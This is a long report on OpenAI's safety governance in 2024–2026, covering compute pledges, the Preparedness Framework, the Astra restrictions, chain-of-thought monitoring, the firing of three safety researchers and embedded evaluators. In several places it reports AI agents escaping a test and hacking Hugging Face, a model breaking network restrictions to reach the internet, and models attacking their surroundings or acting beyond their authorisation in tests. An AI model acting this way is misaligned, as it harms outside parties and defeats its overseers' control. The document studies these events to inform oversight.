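OpenAI broke its promise if it meant that the team would have 20 units from the start, assuming that Kahn's sources are right. If it meant the late schedule, nobody could have said in May 2024 whether the promise was broken. And if the pledge covered every team working on the problem, one team's allocation can't settle the question. But these readings are a weak defence, because the team was the company's chief bet and executives refused its requests for compute. Researchers can't plan much around a promise that lets a company deliver almost nothing for three years.

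### The shift towards safety in 2026

OpenAI made a new claim about safety compute after its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In September 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a news summary of the interview, adds that OpenAI had begun to monitor all its training runs. Specialised language models read the chains of thought of the models in training, and people review whatever they flag.

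Chen's percentage is smaller than the 2023 pledge, but it may represent far more compute. In the invented example, 5% to 10% of the total in July 2026 is 135 to 270 units, compared with 20 for the pledge. Chen's statement is also worth more than a plan because it describes something OpenAI had already done.

His figure is the size of a change, so an outsider can't work out the total without knowing where OpenAI started. If safety work had 2% of the compute before, it would now have 7% to 12%, and if it had 10%, it would now have 15% to 20%. The summary doesn't give a starting point, say whether the shift is permanent or lasts only until the new safeguards are in place, or mention an outside check.

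After the Hugging Face attack, monitoring was probably the most urgent kind of safety work, but it also takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that a new monitoring system for the riskiest work added about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covered. At that rate, monitoring a quarter of the company's compute would use 5% of the total, and monitoring half would use 10%. If monitoring counts toward the shift, it could in principle account for all of it, leaving no extra compute for research into why models misbehave.

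In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, Sam Altman said OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research as well as to monitoring. He didn't say how much went to each. Someone deciding whether to join an alignment research team would want separate figures, because a company can spend heavily on monitoring while its alignment researchers are short of compute.

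Chen had also used a broad category earlier in the year. When researchers who didn't work on language models complained to The Irish Times in February that they were short of compute, he answered that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment. He and the researchers may both have been right, if most of what he called foundational research was on language models. "Safety work" could be defined just as broadly.

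Months before the attack, employees had warned Brockman and other executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its models during training, according to the New York Times. The company moved the compute only after the attack. On 20 September its agents carried out another hack, and OpenAI said its new system flagged the activity 15 minutes after it began. Outsiders may learn more from detection times like this than from a percentage of compute, although this figure also comes from the company.

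### What a checkable promise would contain

A better version of the 2023 pledge is easy to write. With invented numbers, it might read: "In every quarter until July 2027, research on aligning superintelligent AI will receive at least 5% of all the compute OpenAI uses, including compute that serves customers, and never less than 10 million hours on a named type of chip. An outside auditor will inspect the usage records and publish whether OpenAI met both minimums."

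The percentage keeps the budget growing with the company, and the minimum in chip-hours protects it if total compute falls. Counting compute each quarter prevents OpenAI from leaving it all to the last year. Naming the chip matters because an old chip does much less computation in an hour. The auditor can confirm the percentage without revealing OpenAI's total compute, which the company may want to keep from competitors.

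The pledge would also need a list of what counts as this research. Monitoring should have its own line, since it needs more compute as training increases and would otherwise crowd out everything else. If the pledge is to a team, it should specify what happens to the money or the chips when the company reorganises. It should also cover compute the team can't use. A group of 25 might not be able to use 20% of a company's compute sensibly in its first year, and the company could record the unused part and carry it forward. Unused compute wasn't the main problem for Superalignment, because the team kept asking for more than it got.

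Staff should also be free to report a shortfall, because outsiders learned of this one from Leike, after he resigned, and from Kahn's anonymous sources.

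## OpenAI's Preparedness team and the power to hold back a model

While Superalignment worked on AI that didn't exist yet, OpenAI's Preparedness team had to find out whether the company's next model could help cause a catastrophe and what protections it would need. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team too, which OpenAI denied. By the end of September the company had restricted work on one model and shelved the release of another, so someone at OpenAI can evidently hold a model back. It's harder to tell who, or whether having a Preparedness team makes any difference.

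### Three risks and two levels

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy the team worked under. That version made the team responsible for research, testing, monitoring and forecasting, and required it to report regularly to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas and has two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly increases a danger that already exists, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In simplified form, the levels are:

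| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice real help in making a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
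| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or for several months makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 |

A model rated High needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The model then needs such safeguards throughout its development. OpenAI writes the standard itself, so the length of any halt depends on how strict it chooses to make it.

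*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, found the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objected that OpenAI hadn't made clear how much assurance it would want from its safeguards against misuse. But a model reached the Critical level within a year and a half. The objection about assurance is harder to answer, because OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and someone has to decide what is sufficient.

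### From a test result to a decision

Before OpenAI releases a model that might cross one of these levels, the framework requires several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a level. If it is unsure, it can ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.
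3. If the model has crossed a level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

"Leadership" here means the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, usually for a year at a time, and decides how many resources the safeguards get. It can accept whatever risk remains and make decisions without the group taking part. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after the group has made its recommendation.

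Under the framework, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions. Altman sat on that committee himself until September 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The Preparedness team had no right to make decisions in this process, and the 2025 list of decision-making roles doesn't mention it. It could still have considerable influence, because the people who design a test, decide how hard to push the model and write the report largely determine how serious a risk looks to an executive. Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. These rights are useful to someone considering a job at OpenAI, but they don't include a veto.

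The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This matters to an employee who relies on a written threshold, because OpenAI can weaken the safeguards that the threshold triggers without changing the threshold itself.

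### Changes of leadership and neighbouring teams

Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became, as he put it, an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had consolidated governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness.

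OpenAI closed two smaller teams during these years. It disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the second closure in February 2026. OpenAI reassigned the team's seven employees, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team promoted the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so closing it probably had little direct effect on model testing.

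### The disputed reorganisation of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but Astra, OpenAI's next major model, did not.

In the same month, OpenAI moved its safety staff back into the research organisation, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and Scandinaro had moved to studying AI that improves itself. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also described the change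 as part of a restructuring.

OpenAI rejected the report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its original story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject.

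The two accounts may differ mostly over what counts as a team. Three leaders with one boss could be a team, especially if they meet often and agree on common standards. But they could also work in separate groups with no shared budget, and with nobody below Jain responsible for preparedness as a whole. Scandinaro's move doesn't settle the question, because self-improvement is one of the three areas that the framework tracks. An applicant could learn more by asking who compares the risks across the three areas, and whether that person has the staff and compute to do it.

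The reported change was also smaller than it seemed, because several teams already shared the work in April 2025 and Scandinaro ran preparedness for only about five months.

### One central team or several

The main argument for a central team is that somebody has to see all the risks together. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get past the software that confines and monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of the model's other risks. A cyber specialist might discover the hacking skill without realising what it means for a colleague who studies biological weapons. A central team can also apply one standard of evidence to every area. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

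Accountability is another reason. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and staff could afterwards point to a named team as responsible for the decision. That overstates the team's formal role, since the Safety Advisory Group made the recommendation and the chief executive decided. But outsiders could at least ask the team whether it had given a warning.

Spreading the work has advantages too. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, as TNW acknowledges. Assessors who sit beside the engineers may hear about a problem earlier and get it fixed. Few people can judge both a laboratory procedure and a software attack, so a company could reasonably prefer three strong specialist groups to one team of generalists.

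In either structure, much depends on whether the manager responsible for the launch also decides the assessors' pay and promotions. OpenAI says its research leaders report to the head of safety, which should help. TNW describes them as senior people inside the teams that ship the product. Both descriptions could be true if the leaders formally report to the head of safety but work day to day for a manager on a product team.

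The Safety Advisory Group can preserve some of the central view because it receives reports on all three areas. But its members have other jobs, and they learn less from reading a report than they would from running the tests. If the cyber specialists miss something, the group may have no way of noticing.

### The restrictions on Astra

The first big decision after the reported break-up came within about a week. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. The next day, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

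On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads were waiting for more secure computing environments. Safety and alignment work moved to these environments first, though safety researchers also lost some time. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

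This was less than the complete halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model. But OpenAI hadn't yet given Astra that rating, and for a model that it only expects to become Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development. The phrase "cannot rule out" therefore let some of the work continue. That may have been sensible, since OpenAI needed to run the model to test the danger and the protections. It also shows how much freedom the company has to decide when a rule starts to apply.

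OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large training run on 28 August and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, using the same definition of Critical as in 2025. By then it considered its safeguards sufficient, so its public account includes no period in which Astra was officially Critical and all development had stopped.

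OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the rating. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The safeguards had improved too, with Astra refusing 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests when testers tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate leaves about one request in twelve for other protections to catch. OpenAI also used the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

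According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, it planned to let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI was thus willing to sell a somewhat more annoying product to make it safer. Outsiders still had to rely mostly on the company's own tests to judge whether the protections were good enough.

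These events don't clearly favour either structure. The restrictions came after the reported break-up, which suggests that OpenAI can hold back a model without a central Preparedness team. But some of the people and tests involved may well have come from that team, and the attack on Hugging Face had given executives a strong reason to be careful. The central team's record isn't a strong argument for that structure either, since the team still existed at the time of the attack, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring hadn't covered all training and testing in which models used tools. A better team structure might not have closed that gap, but more monitoring probably would have helped.

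OpenAI's posts use "we" for every step and don't name the person who decided. TNW also noted in August that the company hadn't said who made that month's decision. If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group assessed Astra, and Altman or someone he designated approved the release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped plans for a public release in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to keep to its planned launch, so this is probably the best evidence that its safety tests can change a commercial decision.

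It's weaker evidence about the Preparedness team. None of the framework's three areas covers whether a model stays within its instructions, though OpenAI does count good alignment as a safeguard. Alignment researchers could have found this problem without help from specialists in biological or cyber risk. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was better at staying within its authorised scope. It isn't clear whether the next version behaved worse or the tests had become more demanding. Again, it isn't clear who made the decision.

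OpenAI also stopped work more broadly after 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and reached the internet. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI statement.

Employees well below the chief executive now have some power to stop a model too. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, a top-priority alert goes to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November the company also had a "Control Room" that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家.

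Under these rules, doubt leads to a pause, whereas in a release decision the chief executive may go ahead despite doubt. A fairly junior engineer who answers monitoring alerts may therefore have more practical power to stop something than a senior adviser whose recommendation goes to Altman. That power is narrow, because the engineer can pause a suspicious run but can't decide that the company shouldn't build the next model. An applicant should also ask whether anyone has paused a run over a research manager's objections.

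### Robinson's resignation and the case for redundancy

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He thought the process wasn't nearly careful enough.

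Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted protections closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Those industries depend on redundancy, or several independent protections, so that one failure or bad judgment doesn't cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that AI companies should rely more on safety experts from other fields, and that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need a new science of ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

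OpenAI replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

The record supports that last claim, but it also supports part of Robinson's criticism. OpenAI paused its training in the summer after agents attacked another company, and again in September after a model got onto the internet. Both times it fixed the protections after they had failed, much as he describes. The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support the company's case better, because tests prompted them before the models reached the public.

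OpenAI said in August that it had designed its new network controls so that a single breach wouldn't give a model unauthorised internet access. Its process for deciding on a release has less redundancy, because the chief executive appoints the people who advise him and can overrule them. The board is the main independent check, but it depends on directors learning about a problem in time and being willing to reverse a decision.

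In November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and use, with roles for the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The company also wants a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to proceed. On 30 November, OpenAI called for all leading developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

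The outside assessors come closest to what Robinson asked for, since OpenAI's managers don't decide their promotions. If the assessors can publish an unwelcome finding, Altman would find it harder to dismiss a warning from his own staff. They would add more redundancy if a release needed their agreement, but that would take away some of the control that the framework reserves for the chief executive.

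## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. David Robinson, who also worked on safety, left by choice the same month. OpenAI says the three it fired mishandled sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute, but it matters to applicants because talking to outsiders was part of the job for at least two of the three.

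### The researchers and their outside contacts

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought. They argued that this written reasoning gives people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that companies should preserve it. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times.

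By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps, which would leave less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets.

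Korbak's outside contact was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine some of its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak the technical point of contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

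Greenblatt was therefore an authorised investigator for one purpose and an outside campaigner for another, which must have made it harder to tell which conversations with him OpenAI had approved.

Reports give less detail about Wang's daily work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, says all three worked on safety and alignment teams. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. Wang also signed an employee petition for pacing.

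### From a leaked design to an open letter

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

In late September OpenAI's security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the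 date as 1 October.

The researchers posted an open letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. It made three recommendations, which thezvi reprints:

1. OpenAI must keep its September commitment to embed outside safety auditors, and must not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.
2. It must preserve the ability to monitor its frontier models.
3. It must keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and the rest of the field.

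The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI had already told its staff in a memo on 7 October that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. In a public statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't say what the breach was.

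### The two accounts compared

The table draws on the letter, OpenAI's statements, and what the three have told reporters or posted online.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers | What neither side has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext | Which policies, which information, and when |
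| The leak about Astra | It suspected them of passing model designs to Greenblatt | They deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source | Evidence of who told The Information |
| Contact with outsiders | They went outside established procedures | It was part of their work, and they coordinated it with board members and executives | Written permission, or the rules that applied at the time |
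| Use of Signal | The company hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The messages |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't the problem | OpenAI gave it as the reason for firing her | What she did wrong, if the access wasn't the problem |
| Explanation | The misconduct went beyond the work with an outside evaluator | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | What the further misconduct was |

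Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but it didn't, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive at once.

OpenAI has a fair reason for saying little in public. It generally keeps employment matters private, and a precise account of a leaked design could reveal more of the design. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that might have cleared their senders. But privacy doesn't explain why the company would withhold the details from the three researchers. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write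 to them with specific concerns.

Both accounts could also be partly true. Korbak could have broken a rule about messaging apps while doing the work OpenAI had assigned him, and the company could have enforced that rule against its critics while ignoring it for others. To judge whether the enforcement was selective, an outsider would need to know what happened to other employees who discussed work on Signal.

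The letter said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Korbak later said they feared talking to outside groups as well as raising concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an obvious interest, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI is right about the misconduct. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations are still safe. Clear rules would fix much of this without requiring OpenAI to discuss the three cases.

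### Why safety researchers talk to outsiders

One company can't keep AI models' reasoning readable for long by itself. If models that write down less of their reasoning turn out to perform better, a company that builds them gains an advantage, and its competitors have a reason to copy it. People at several companies therefore have to agree on which designs to avoid, and they have to talk to each other before anyone has announced a product. OpenAI accepted in its 9 October statement that keeping reasoning readable needs a commitment from the whole industry.

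Outsiders also find mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that third-party assessments help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. Outside assessors have blind spots too, and a company's employees can point them out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said of such employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Her remark appears in another NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

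Companies still have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor may need only a short description to copy a valuable technique, and an attacker can use details of a safeguard to get around it. Architecture, the internal design of a model, is probably the hardest case, because it helps determine whether people can read the model's reasoning and is also among the secrets companies guard most closely. Even a proposal with the secrets removed can give something away, since readers may infer from an argument against a particular design that somebody is considering it.

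An evaluator can get around part of this problem by testing the finished model. If the model's written reasoning reliably shows what it is about to do, the evaluator doesn't need to know how it works inside. OpenAI has released tests of this kind. But these tests can only be run on a model that already exists, whereas Balesni wanted companies to rule out certain designs before building them.

### The promise of employee-like access

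An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a company is similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman, who spoke of "employee-like access", promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had employee-level access to its models. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable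 to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except for certain categories, including model architectures. METR's team may therefore have trouble examining the question Balesni was working on.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, with narrower terms. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | Subject | Publication |
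|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | No prior approval; limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | One assessment agreed, a second under discussion | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings after redaction |
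| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI hasn't delivered what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. It also reports that METR's assignment is smaller than METR had proposed.

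The arrangements still have some strengths. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and give the complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, to which it can also take complaints. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. According to thezvi, OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than a private report that the company could ignore, but they depend on OpenAI letting assessors see enough to find the problem.

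The programme's rules on contact between employees and Apollo are the closest thing to the new rules that the letter asked for. OpenAI approves in advance which of its staff Apollo may talk to. If another employee contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

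Von Arx objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that the industry has no standards for such work yet. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Approved employees now have clearer permission than Korbak seems to have had, but OpenAI will probably hear about it if anyone else contacts Apollo on their own initiative, which gives other employees a clearer reason to stay quiet. The rules also don't help with work like Balesni's, which involved other companies and independent researchers. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over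 small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised access.

Apollo's four-month period and Transluce's six-week period both run into 2027, so it's too early to judge the programme by its findings. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment, with broader access, early that year.

### Earlier disputes over secrecy at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

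In Aschenbrenner's account, the trouble began earlier, with a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't protecting its model weights and research secrets well enough against foreign spies. He showed it to the board after a major security incident and received an official warning from HR. Before firing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

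Aschenbrenner's case resembles the later ones in that OpenAI objected to a document sent to outsiders, while the employee attributed the firing to his own criticism. The resemblance doesn't show which side was right either time. But Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly why it fired him, so he could at least contest the reason in public. Korbak and Balesni say they got no such explanation.

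OpenAI's exit agreements, which banned departing employees from criticising the company, became public a month after he left. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. The threat was serious because equity can be a large part of an AI researcher's pay. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company stopped using the ban and released most former employees from it.

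In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that they said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about the risks their employers were creating, and noted that they offered few details. The signatories asked for a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and for companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. An evaluator such as METR could be that independent organisation, but under OpenAI's November rules an employee can't approach Apollo anonymously and expect a substantive conversation.

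OpenAI has a published policy on raising concerns. The company says that the policy prohibits retaliation, that employees may report to government agencies, and that they have had an anonymous line for internal reports since April 2024. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier AI company at the time of its review, when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published nothing comparable. However, a ban on retaliation is of limited use when the company and the employee disagree about why it fired them.

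### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the company as subject to the act.

The law's whistleblower section covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes many people on safety teams, but an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger may fall outside it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

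- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, which means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- the company has violated the act.

The law then protects a disclosure to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to the person who made the report. If a fired employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons.

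Outside evaluators, researchers at other companies and journalists aren't on the list of recipients. Balesni's talks with a board member and an executive might count as protected disclosures if they concerned a sufficiently serious danger. Neither his messages to Greenblatt nor Korbak's would count, even though outside contact was part of Korbak's job. An older California law protects employees in any role when they report a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior, but it doesn't protect disclosures to evaluators either.

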